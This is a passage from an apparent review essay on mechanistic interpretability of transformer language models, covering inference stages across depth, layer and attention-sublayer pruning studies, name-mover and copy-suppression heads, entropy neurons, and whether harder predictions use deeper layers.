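The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. The evidence for detokenization includes an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B that moves information from the first tokens of a split word to its last one. It also includes the finding that attention becomes less local with depth, but Csordás and colleagues object that this could mean either that later layers use more distant context or that they attend to more tokens at once.

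In the word-sense test, classifiers predict whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaks in the middle layers but stays below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The peak may be real, but the classifiers recover only a little of the information about word sense.

To study the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran some layers twice. Repeating a block of five layers in the later half made the final prediction more certain, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved results on some benchmarks. The benchmark gains suggest that these layers do something more useful than increase certainty, which can rise without changing the order of the tokens.

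Lad and colleagues also describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. They say that one layer can take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow other routes. The version published the following year, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the account a hypothesis at the end of its abstract, whereas the preprint called it a framework.

### Are two phases a coarser version of four stages?

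The two halves that Csordás and colleagues describe can be read as a coarser version of the four stages, with two stages in each half. Both accounts order computation by depth and place a change near the middle, where layers stop building features and start working on the next token.

Kervadec and colleagues similarly suggest that their minimal core, because it is mostly in early layers, might perform detokenization and feature engineering, and that their refinement phase relies on later layers for the other two stages.

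The minimal core is better described as a thin version of all four stages than as feature engineering alone. According to Lad and colleagues, a model makes little progress towards predicting the next token during feature engineering. But the core recovers the most likely next token, so it must also contain whatever turns features into a prediction. About a fifth of its edges lie outside the early and early-middle layers, or about 1,000 in the example with 5,022 edges.

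The order also differs, since a growing trace adds the final layers first, whereas the four stages follow the order in which the model runs. Construction and refinement are therefore a separate claim about how much of the graph a prediction requires, and either account could be right even if the other were wrong.

### Removing the deeper layers permanently

Pruning research removes whole blocks of layers to make models cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they compared the stream entering it with the stream leaving it, using the angle between the two vectors:

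*d* = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means they are perpendicular. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, which was usually among the deeper layers but did not include the last one. They then "healed" many of the models by training small additions to the remaining weights on 164 or 328 million tokens.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly. It helped much more with next-token prediction on ordinary web text, where the healed models' loss rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed.

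The models kept choosing the right answer while their full distributions gradually got worse, which seems to support late refinement. But a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank the right answer first among four options, which is much easier than picking out the most likely token from a whole vocabulary. The healed models could also have relearned some of what the missing layers did.

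The researchers' simpler method shows how much healing can matter. It removed the deepest layers except the last, without comparing angles, and required healing afterward. The results nearly matched those of the main method. Without healing, removing layers 41 to 79 of an 80-layer model is the same as applying the logit lens after layer 40, with the model's last layer kept as part of the lens. Healing plays a role similar to the tuned lens's training, so a healed model's success doesn't show that the prediction was already readable at layer 40.

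### Mathematics and long answers

Performance on other tasks drops after far fewer layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues report that any amount of pruning lowers scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for an everyday scene. They conclude that deeper layers matter for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

The damage on HellaSwag is compatible with refinement, because the usual scoring compares the probabilities of whole endings, and small errors in many probabilities can change which ending scores highest. On GSM8K, the model has to write out its reasoning, and one wrong token can spoil the answer, so a small loss of accuracy per token can look like the loss of an ability. For example, if a pruned model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, only about 37% of its 100-token answers will avoid one.

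*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested arithmetic without having the model generate text. Removing layers near the middle still substantially lowered accuracy and the probability of the right answer, so mistakes that accumulate during generation can't be the whole explanation. When models did generate text, removing single layers at certain depths severely reduced performance on GSM8K and a programming test, while performance on a summarisation task declined comparatively little.

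Which layers cause this damage when removed depends on the model. Llama failed at arithmetic most often without its mid-depth layers, and Qwen without its deeper ones, although this comparison comes from inspecting individual answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports that removing early layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions by up to 6 percentage points, and that removing middle layers lowered it too.

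Much of the harm to Llama's mathematics comes from losing layers that Csordás and colleagues wouldn't describe as refining. Qwen fits this account less well. Its models tolerated the least pruning in Gromov and colleagues' experiments, their cosine turns positive later in the network, and their arithmetic depends on deeper layers. These results come from different generations of Qwen, but they suggest that a division at half depth is partly a feature of Llama rather than a general rule.

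Long reasoning is even more sensitive to layer removal. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) studied two models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B, whose answers normally improve when they write longer chains of reasoning. Earlier pruning work had removed 20 to 30% of a model's layers with little effect on perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy. But removing just two or three layers from these two models eliminated the benefit of longer reasoning. Generating several answers in parallel still helped somewhat.

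Some of the changes behind these failures can be described as "refinement", but the word understates their importance. Suppose that halfway through a model, the residual stream gives "54" a slightly higher probability than "56" as the answer to 7 × 8, and a late layer reverses their order. The distribution has hardly changed, but the answer is now right, and every later step of the calculation will build on it.

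The trace experiments don't cover such cases, because Kervadec and colleagues used only Wikipedia passages and predicted one token for each. Extracting traces for GSM8K solutions would show whether 0.1% of the edges are still enough when the next token is the result of a calculation, and whether those edges are still mostly in the early layers.

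## How later attention heads and MLPs change the prediction

Skipping a whole layer removes both its attention heads and its MLP, so it can't show which of them changes the prediction. Kervadec and colleagues report that attention edges make up about half of the minimal core, and that this share grows as the trace expands beyond 1% of the graph. They take this growth as a sign that attention plays a key role in refinement.

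### Why attention's share has to rise

Most of the growth would happen whatever attention does. In the example model with a text of 50 tokens, only 4,653 edges are MLP or residual edges, which sets a minimum for attention's share at each size:

| Trace size | Edges | Lowest possible share of attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,271 | 0% |
| 1% | 12,711 | 63% |
| 2% | 25,421 | 82% |
| 10% | 127,105 | 96% |
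| 100% | 1,271,053 | 99.6% |

The later layers' share also has to rise. The later half of the model has only about a fifth of the minimal core, but it must end up with about half of the graph because every layer except the last has the same number of attention edges.

An intervention is needed to show that late attention plays a causal role in the prediction. One could zero only the attention edges in the later half of an otherwise complete model, then measure the total variation distance from the full model's output and how often the top token changes. If late attention refines the prediction, the distance should grow while the top token usually stays the same. Repeating the test on the late MLPs would show whether they or late attention affect the prediction more.

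Another test would take a trace that covers 1% of the graph and add every missing MLP and residual edge, which amount to less than 0.4% of the graph. Any remaining error would then be due to missing attention edges. Kervadec and colleagues report neither test.

### The order in which candidates settle

Refinement could mean that a model's top-ranked token settles first, then its second-ranked token, then its third. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) looked for this order with the logit lens in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*. They count a rank as settled at a layer if its token stays the same in all later layers. In their GPT2-XL example, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

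They applied this definition to the top five ranks on 60,000 tokens of news text, keeping only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. For each position they computed

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of ranks in which the higher rank settles strictly first, and *D* is the number of all other pairs, including ties. The average was 0.187, which means that about 59% of pairs settled in order. Randomly shuffled layers never gave an average that high, so the tendency is real, but it is weak. GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing, also shows it, with about 54% of pairs in order.

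Part of the order follows from how rankings work. When the first and second tokens swap, both ranks change, but when the second and third swap, the first rank stays the same. Lower-ranked tokens also tend to have similar probabilities, so a small change in their logits can reorder them. Neither effect requires the model to process the ranks one at a time.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model treats each rank as a separate task and switches tasks when a token settles. A simple classifier could identify, with 91% accuracy, which rank the model was supposedly working on from its residual stream, compared with 20% for guessing. For the untrained model, the classifier reached 86%, compared with 33% for guessing, so much of this information doesn't come from training.

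They also tried to trigger the switch. In one text, GPT2-XL predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 in the first case and layer 40 in the second. When they copied the layer 25 vector at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the", the second prediction settled at layer 26 instead. Across 200 such pairs, vectors from the settling layer or later often had this effect, and vectors from earlier layers almost never did. But a vector from the settling layer or later already favours "artist" when decoded, while one from just before that layer favours another word. This difference could explain the result without a switch.

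When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct 32% of the time if that second choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was decided only in the last layer. Early settling may be more common on easier texts, but the difference suggests that the lower-ranked choices are not just noise.

These results are consistent with the top token tending to settle before the others, at least where it settles early enough to be included. They don't show which components determine the other tokens, a question Lioubashevski and colleagues leave to future ablation studies.

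### A name that rises and is then cut

Researchers have identified some of these components on narrow tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles the task with names described earlier, in which "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

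Wang and colleagues describe a sequence of steps, in which the first number in an attention head's name is its layer, counted from 0:

- At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has appeared before.
- Others bring this information to the last position, where it steers later attention away from "John".
- Three attention heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. The researchers call them name movers.
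- Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. These are the negative name movers.

The researchers measured an attention head's direct effect on the logits by replacing its output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They changed only the head's direct route to the logits, not its effect on other attention heads. Replacing the name movers' output greatly reduced the gap between the two names' logits, and replacing the negative name movers' output increased it.

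To test whether these attention heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the matrices that determine what the head writes, and looked at the resulting logits. For each name mover, the original name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average attention head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head.

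The following table shows how such contributions might add up for one prompt. The individual numbers are invented, but their total matches the average gap.

| Contribution | Change in the gap | "Mary" now leads by | Times as probable as "John" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything else | +0.30 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Attention head 9.6 | +2.00 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Attention head 9.9 | +2.60 | 4.90 | 134 |
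| Attention head 10.0 | +1.20 | 6.10 | 446 |
| Attention head 10.7 | −1.60 | 4.50 | 90 |
| Attention head 11.10 | −0.94 | 3.56 | 35 |

"Mary" stays ahead of "John" throughout, but the last two contributions change the distribution substantially. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%. If the negative name movers affected only the logit of "Mary", removing them would raise its probability to about 92%. The total variation distance between the distributions with and without them would be 0.43, although "Mary" is probably the top token in both.

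Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose the right name follows in only half of such texts. Predicting it with 92% confidence would then give an average loss of 1.33, compared with 0.69 at 49% confidence. If the name followed 92% of the time, the 49% prediction would have the higher loss. Suppressing the name therefore helps only if the earlier attention heads tend to be overconfident.

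The name movers are also in the last quarter of the model, but they supply the leading candidate instead of refining the prediction. Late attention can therefore choose the top token as well as adjust its probability, and we can't tell which it is doing from a larger share of late attention edges in a trace.

### Do other attention heads work the same way?

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reached a similar classification from the model's weights alone. It identified all three name movers in GPT-2 small as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. Each of these five attention heads also performed many other functions.

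Suppression can also help the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that attention head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, lowers the logit of "John" on the same task. This increases the lead of "Mary" and makes the prediction more certain, whereas hedging would make it less certain.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general pattern. If earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, a suppressing attention head attends to that word and lowers its logit. This makes the model less likely to repeat words too confidently.

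Copy suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret, because an attention head that responds to a strong prediction suppresses it less when it weakens. If removing attention head 9.9 caused the last two heads in the table to reduce the gap by 1.20 instead of 2.54, the final gap would fall from 3.56 to 2.30. That drop of 1.26 is about half of the 2.60 that head 9.9 contributed, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would underestimate its contribution.

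### What late MLPs add

An MLP's output is also a sum. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ is the vector that the neuron writes, then

*m* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Ignoring the final normalisation, we can multiply each *v*ᵢ by the output matrix to get a fixed number for each token. The neuron adds that number, multiplied by its activation, to the token's logit. If the number for "Paris" is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the neuron adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", which makes "Paris" about seven times as probable relative to tokens whose logits the neuron doesn't change.

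Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this decomposition to argue that MLPs build predictions by promoting groups of related tokens. Drawing on later research, Lad and colleagues distinguish prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, from suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a small set. Prediction neurons become more common in the second half of the models they studied, and suppression neurons are concentrated near the end. But counting neurons by their weights doesn't show how much they change a particular prediction, because their activations vary with the text.

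Other late neurons, such as neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, adjust the model's confidence without favouring a particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. They work largely through the final normalisation. A neuron can add a vector to the residual stream that has almost no direct effect on the logits but makes the stream longer, so that normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

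Suppose the stream has a length of 3 and such a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length becomes 5, so after normalisation all the logits are three-fifths of what they would have been without the neuron. In the earlier example with five words, this would reduce the probability of "table" from 0.50 to 0.37 and raise the other four, a total variation distance of 0.13. The words would stay in the same order.

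Token frequency neurons instead move the predicted probabilities towards or away from each word's general frequency. If a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each word's frequency to that word's logit, the probability of a word 1,000 times as common as another roughly doubles relative to the other's. The same study found that less confident outputs tend to be closer to general word frequencies.

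Entropy neurons come closest to refinement in the strict sense, because they can change every probability without changing the order of the tokens. Token frequency neurons can also change the top token when two candidates have similar probabilities. Both types are in MLPs, so attention is not always the main source of late refinement. But these examples come from GPT-2 and similar models, which are much smaller and older than the ones in the trace study. For newer models, most of the evidence comes from removing entire attention sublayers, each containing all the attention heads in one layer.

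### Removing attention sublayers

If late attention did most of the refining, one might expect a model to suffer without it. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed attention sublayers and MLPs separately. They scored each one by

*S* = 1 − cosine similarity(*X*, *Y*)

where *X* is the stream before the sublayer and *Y* is the stream after it, and removed those with the lowest scores without retraining the model. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the first three models and on four for the two Llama 3 models:

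| Model | Full model | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs | Without half the attention sublayers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | not reported |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.6 | 67.4 | not reported | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.1 | 75.1 | not reported | 73.3 |

The method tends to remove deeper sublayers first, apart from the last few. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) lists the order of removal for Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. On one set of texts, the method removed the attention sublayers in layers 15 to 30 before any others.

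Other pruning studies also found that models can lose many of their attention sublayers and keep most of their performance. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention sublayers from Llama 2 13B, starting from the end, and reports a 1.8% fall in average performance. (Another version of the paper gives 0.9%.) In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of its performance without 12 of its 32 attention sublayers. However, removing attention seems to harm smaller models more. *DeltaLLM* (2025) applied the method of He and colleagues to Phi 3.5 and found larger losses than the original study reported for Llama 70B.

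*ShortGPT* (2024) removed parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on 100 passages from books. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to each actual next token, not on benchmark answers. It rose from 7.60 to 7.65 without that layer's attention and to 12.35 without its MLP, so the MLP does far more in that layer to give the actual next token a high probability. Attention could still matter for individual texts, since gains on some tokens can offset losses on others.

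### How large is the conflict with the traces?

The disagreement looks smaller when we count edges. In the example model, with a text of 100 tokens, every attention sublayer except the last has 161,600 edges, or 3.2% of the graph. Removing 12 attention sublayers leaves a subgraph with about 61% of all edges. Based on the trace results, a subgraph of that size should already reproduce most of the distribution. Given the refinement phase, we would therefore expect a small loss from removing these sublayers.

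The two results conflict only if attention's growing share means that it is especially important for refinement, which the trace sizes alone don't show. The pruning score depends on how much a sublayer changes the direction of the stream, which is nearly what relative contributions measure. Csordás and colleagues found that relative contributions fall most for attention in the later half of the model, so the low pruning scores of late attention sublayers are not independent evidence for or against attention's importance.

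The pruning results also don't apply to all late attention. Llama 3 8B loses 0.2 points without its 8 lowest-scoring attention sublayers, 1.8 without the lowest 12 and 12.2 without the lowest 16. Removing those 16 lowers its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 65.5 to 38.2. If the order is similar to that of Llama 3.1 8B, those 16 include nearly all the attention sublayers in the later half of the model.

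### Benchmarks may miss the damage

The 2024 study by He and colleagues tested only accuracy, but a pruned model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy while its full distribution gets worse, as in the experiments by Gromov and colleagues. Lioubashevski and colleagues similarly object that pruning research considers only the top prediction. They suggest that some of the apparent redundancy could be computation that determines lower-ranked tokens, but they don't test this.

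A later study by some of the same researchers comes closer to a test. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared multiple-choice questions with tasks where the model has to write an answer. They used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B:

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
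| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Average of five generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the same number of attention sublayers left multiple-choice accuracy intact but lowered the model's score on generation by about two-fifths. So a model can be damaged without losing benchmark accuracy. The damage may be in the lower ranks of the distribution, but rare mistakes in the top token can also spoil long answers. At 100 tokens per solution, an error rate of 0.3% per token would explain the fall on GSM8K.

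The researchers attribute much of the difference to softmax. Two sets of logits can have almost perfect cosine similarity even when their probabilities differ considerably. For example, in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with logits of magnitude about 5, raising one logit by 2 lowers the cosine similarity by less than two millionths but multiplies that token's odds by 7.4.

To measure the effect of pruning, researchers replaced one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 7B with its pruned version and kept the others unchanged. The residual stream and the logits usually stayed similar to the originals, but the probabilities changed much more. The researchers decoded the stream right after the altered layer, much as the logit lens does, so the result shows that a small change in the stream can produce a large change in probabilities at that point. It doesn't show how much of the change remains in the final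 output.

A retrieval model converts a text into a vector and compares it with the vectors of other texts, so small changes throughout the vector can matter. In E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained for retrieval, removing eight attention sublayers lowered the average score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 56.8. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) suggests that attention is needed to gather information from the whole text into the last position's vector. Models that average the vectors of all positions were less affected by removing attention. But retrieval training may have made attention more important in E5-Mistral, so the result doesn't directly apply to next-word prediction.

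### Small contributions and spare components

Late attention might also matter through many small contributions that add up. The pruning score makes this easy to miss because it is roughly proportional to the square of a contribution's length relative to the stream. A sublayer that adds a perpendicular vector a fifth as long as the stream scores only 0.02, but ten such sublayers writing in the same direction would together add a vector twice as long as the original stream.

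The accelerating losses in Llama 3 8B are consistent with small contributions that add up, but we would also expect them from removing the least important sublayers first. Removing the same sublayers one at a time, then in groups, would show whether removing a group does more damage than the individual removals combined.

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why attention changes the stream so little. Attention heads concentrate on a few positions, the vectors at different positions have become similar, and the outputs of attention are small compared with the stream. The paper reports the same redundancy in models with random weights, so the low scores come partly from the transformer's design and needn't reflect a division of labour the model learned. An untrained model has no useful predictions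 to lose, so it can't show which attention sublayers a trained model could do without.

Which layers look redundant also depends on the measure. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared two objectives for choosing which whole layers to remove from three families of models. The objectives selected different layers, which suggests there may be no single ranking of layers by importance. The study didn't separate attention from MLPs, but the same could be true of attention sublayers.

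Finally, other components may take over when some are missing. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of this in GPT-2 small, where backup attention heads begin to copy the right name only when the regular name movers are removed. Removing components one at a time can therefore mislead. On the same task, the model still performed well after losing any single MLP beyond the first layer, but it could no longer do the task after losing all of them.

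These experiments cover one kind of sentence in a model from 2019. Pruning studies of newer models show that many attention sublayers are dispensable on certain benchmarks. They don't establish whether other sublayers compensate for the missing ones or the benchmarks don't need them. Kervadec and colleagues extracted traces from Mistral 7B, which He and colleagues pruned in 2024. Measuring the pruned model's total variation distance on the same Wikipedia passages would show how much of the distribution late attention changes.

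## Which predictions need more computation

If a language model makes a rough prediction with little computation and uses the rest to refine it, easy tokens should need less computation than hard ones. Many other accounts of these models imply the same difference, so finding it would only weakly support two phases. Researchers have looked for it by counting edges, by finding the layer where a token first becomes the top prediction, and by testing whether harder problems use deeper layers. Their results seem to disagree.

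### Uncertain predictions and larger traces

Kervadec and colleagues scored each text by its computation density, the area under its error curve, which is higher when a trace needs more edges to match the full model. They compared this score with the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when the model is less certain. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across the ten models, with a mean of 0.22. At that mean, one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

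On texts with low entropy, small traces came close to a perfect match, while texts with high entropy had a longer refinement phase. Part of this difference comes from softmax. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, and that the leading token's logit is ahead by 6 in a confident prediction and by 1 in an uncertain one. The total variation distance then depends on how much of this lead a trace recovers:

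| Share of the lead recovered | Error, confident prediction | Error, uncertain prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A trace that recovers none of the lead has a larger error on the confident prediction than on the uncertain one, but once it recovers half the lead, its error on the confident prediction is smaller. Uncertain predictions would therefore have a longer refinement phase even if the traces recovered the logits at the same rate for both kinds of prediction. Comparing the errors in the logits as well would show whether uncertain predictions take more computation.

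Different models tend to need large traces for the same texts. The correlation between two models' densities averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.71. The researchers conclude that density depends mostly on the text and little on the model's architecture or size.

The length of the texts could explain some of this agreement. Trace size is measured as a share of the graph, which grows with roughly the square of the text's length. If the traces for a long passage and a short one have similar numbers of edges, the long passage's trace will be a smaller share of its graph in every model. The researchers don't report correcting for the variation in passage length. Comparing passages of equal length would be a simple check.

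### Do small traces encode word frequency?

Density correlates negatively with the frequency of the most likely token (−0.45 to −0.22). Kervadec and colleagues infer from this that sparse traces are enough to encode "superficial statistics, such as unigram frequency", meaning how common each token is regardless of context.

Other explanations fit the same correlation. After "in the middle of", for example, a trace might recover "the" because it encodes the general frequency of "the", because it encodes that "the" often follows "of", or because it encodes that a noun phrase comes next. In each case, the model predicts a common word and the trace needs few edges. A trace that encoded only general frequency would give the same distribution for every text, so it would also predict "the" after "Marie Curie was born in", where that is wrong.

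The outputs of the small traces could distinguish these explanations. One could measure each trace's total variation distance from three distributions: overall token frequencies, the frequencies of tokens that follow the current one, and the full model's output. If small traces were closest to the first, and larger ones moved towards the second and then the third, that would directly support the researchers' interpretation. Texts where the full model predicts a rare word would be the most informative, because a frequency-based trace should predict a common word there.

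### Rare words and longer contexts

In their January paper, Kervadec and colleagues measured density while models wrote their own text. They had each of five models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, continue the same 660 short prompts from fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, writing 30 tokens for each prompt. They trained a regression model to predict the density of each word from its frequency and position in the text.

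Rarer words had higher density in all five models. However, the researchers gave each word the highest density among its tokens, and tokenizers tend to split rare words into more tokens. This alone makes rare words look denser. If each token's density were a random number between 0.2 and 0.8, one-token words would average 0.50 and three-token words 0.65.

Density fell as the context grew in three of the five models and stayed flatter in the other two. The researchers had expected it to fall, because later words are easier to predict from what came before. But the graph also grows with the context. With 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, it has about 211,000 edges at 20 tokens and 1.27 million at 50. If a model needed the same number of edges at both lengths, its density would be only a sixth as large at 50 tokens. Later words could therefore need as many edges as earlier ones, or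 more, even where density fell.

In the January paper, the correlation with entropy was also weak, from 0.06 to 0.28, and the mean correlation between models was 0.48. These figures are close to those in the May paper, even though the two papers give different estimates of how many edges a prediction needs. The extraction method seems to affect the ranking of texts less than it affects the absolute trace sizes, although text length could have affected both rankings.

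### When a token first takes the lead

To measure how difficult a token is to predict, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranks highest. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached first place near layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it near layer 20. The order was similar when the researchers instead used the layer after which the token stayed in first place.

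They also checked how often the lens's top token at each layer matched the model's final prediction. At layer 10, the two matched almost twice as often when the final prediction was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

Some of this gap may arise because the lens tends to predict common words when it has little information, so its early predictions are more likely to match when the model's final prediction is "the". A fairer test would compare how often the lens ranks "the" first at layer 5 when the final prediction is "the" with how often it does so when the final prediction is something else. If the rates were 90% and 80%, layer 5 would contain little evidence for "the".

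The researchers also studied factual answers, using a collection of facts called MQuAKE. For single-token answers, the correct token became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer became the top prediction only around layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

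The later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones leave few options, as with the word after "New York". Gupta and colleagues suggest that short and long answers differ because the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can start. But names that take several tokens also tend to be rarer, so the difference could come from frequency. The first-token and second-token averages also come from different samples, with 353 and 2,085 prompts respectively for two-token answers in Pythia.

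In wrong answers, the last token still became the top prediction at an earlier layer than the first token did. However, the first token of a long answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less computation. If the first token of a long answer needed extra layers because the model was anticipating the remaining tokens, one might expect it to need them in wrong answers too.

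### The options first, then the choice

Gupta and colleagues also studied tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU (options A to D) and a sentiment test ("positive" or "negative"). Each prompt contained four solved examples. In the tuned lens's predictions, the valid options reached the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers. Their order changed in the second half as the model settled on one.

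The researchers tested this with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They ran the model on a sentiment question and saved the vector at the position where it writes its answer. Then they ran an MMLU question and replaced the vector at the same layer with the saved one. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the MMLU letters, because later attention heads could draw on the MMLU question and its examples. When they did it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

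They also used the lens to predict the layer at which this change would happen, choosing the first layer where the valid options filled the top places (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). The prediction was good for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but too late for Llama 3 8B. In that model, "neutral" was often among the top two tokens in the sentiment task, though it wasn't an option, and in MMLU one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case. The model's predictions had apparently narrowed to the right kind of answer well before the exact options filled the top places.

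The patching experiment shows the layer at which the vector becomes limited to one task's set of answers. It doesn't show that the model chooses an answer from that set later, because a vector that produces "positive" might have acquired the set and the choice at the same layer. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers would test this. If patching began to produce the first question's letter only several layers after the set became fixed, the model would be settling on the set first and choosing the answer later.

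If a prediction needs more computation, several candidate tokens are ranked closely halfway through the model, and the later layers determine which is most likely. That would fit poorly with a division in which early layers find the top token and later ones adjust the other probabilities.

### Harder problems don't seem to use deeper layers

Csordás and colleagues expected problems with more steps to use more layers, because a transformer can use the result of one step only in a later layer. They tested this with a depth score. For each layer *l*, they skipped the layer at some positions and measured its effect *e*ₗ on later tokens, using either the change in later layers' contributions or the change in the output. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

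*d* = Σ *l* · *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ

In a model with three layers and effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (3 + 4 + 3) / 6, or about 1.7. If the effects were 1, 2 and 3 instead, it would be about 2.3.

They computed the score on 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE. A two-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where a person was born. The score didn't rise with difficulty level or number of hops in either Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3.

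A related test measured how long the model kept using a token's information by replacing that token's vector at one layer with an average vector. In a short arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers until about the middle of the network. If the model solved the steps in sequence, one would expect the numbers for later steps to stay in use longer, but they did not.

The depth score could miss some differences between easy and hard problems. It uses the largest effect over all tokens and examples, so a single difficult token in one easy problem can give a late layer a high value. Harder problems could then contain many more such tokens without raising the score. The score also excludes computation that affects only the current token, which the same researchers say is mostly what the second half of Llama does.

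Hu and colleagues used measures that include the current token and also found no clear increase in depth on harder tasks. They compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a high-school mathematics contest. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine turned positive at 64% of the model's depth on HellaSwag, 75% on GSM8K and 68% on AIME24. The overlap with the final top five tokens passed 0.3 at 96% of the depth on all three, so a harder task could have delayed it by only one more layer. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either. The researchers attribute these models' better results to writing more text rather than to deeper processing of each token.

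### One answer, one token

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues used questions with one-word answers because averages over whole solutions can hide differences between tokens. Each question is a short story that describes a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model should complete with "grandson". They generated 100 stories for each chain length and used the logit lens to decode every layer at the last position.

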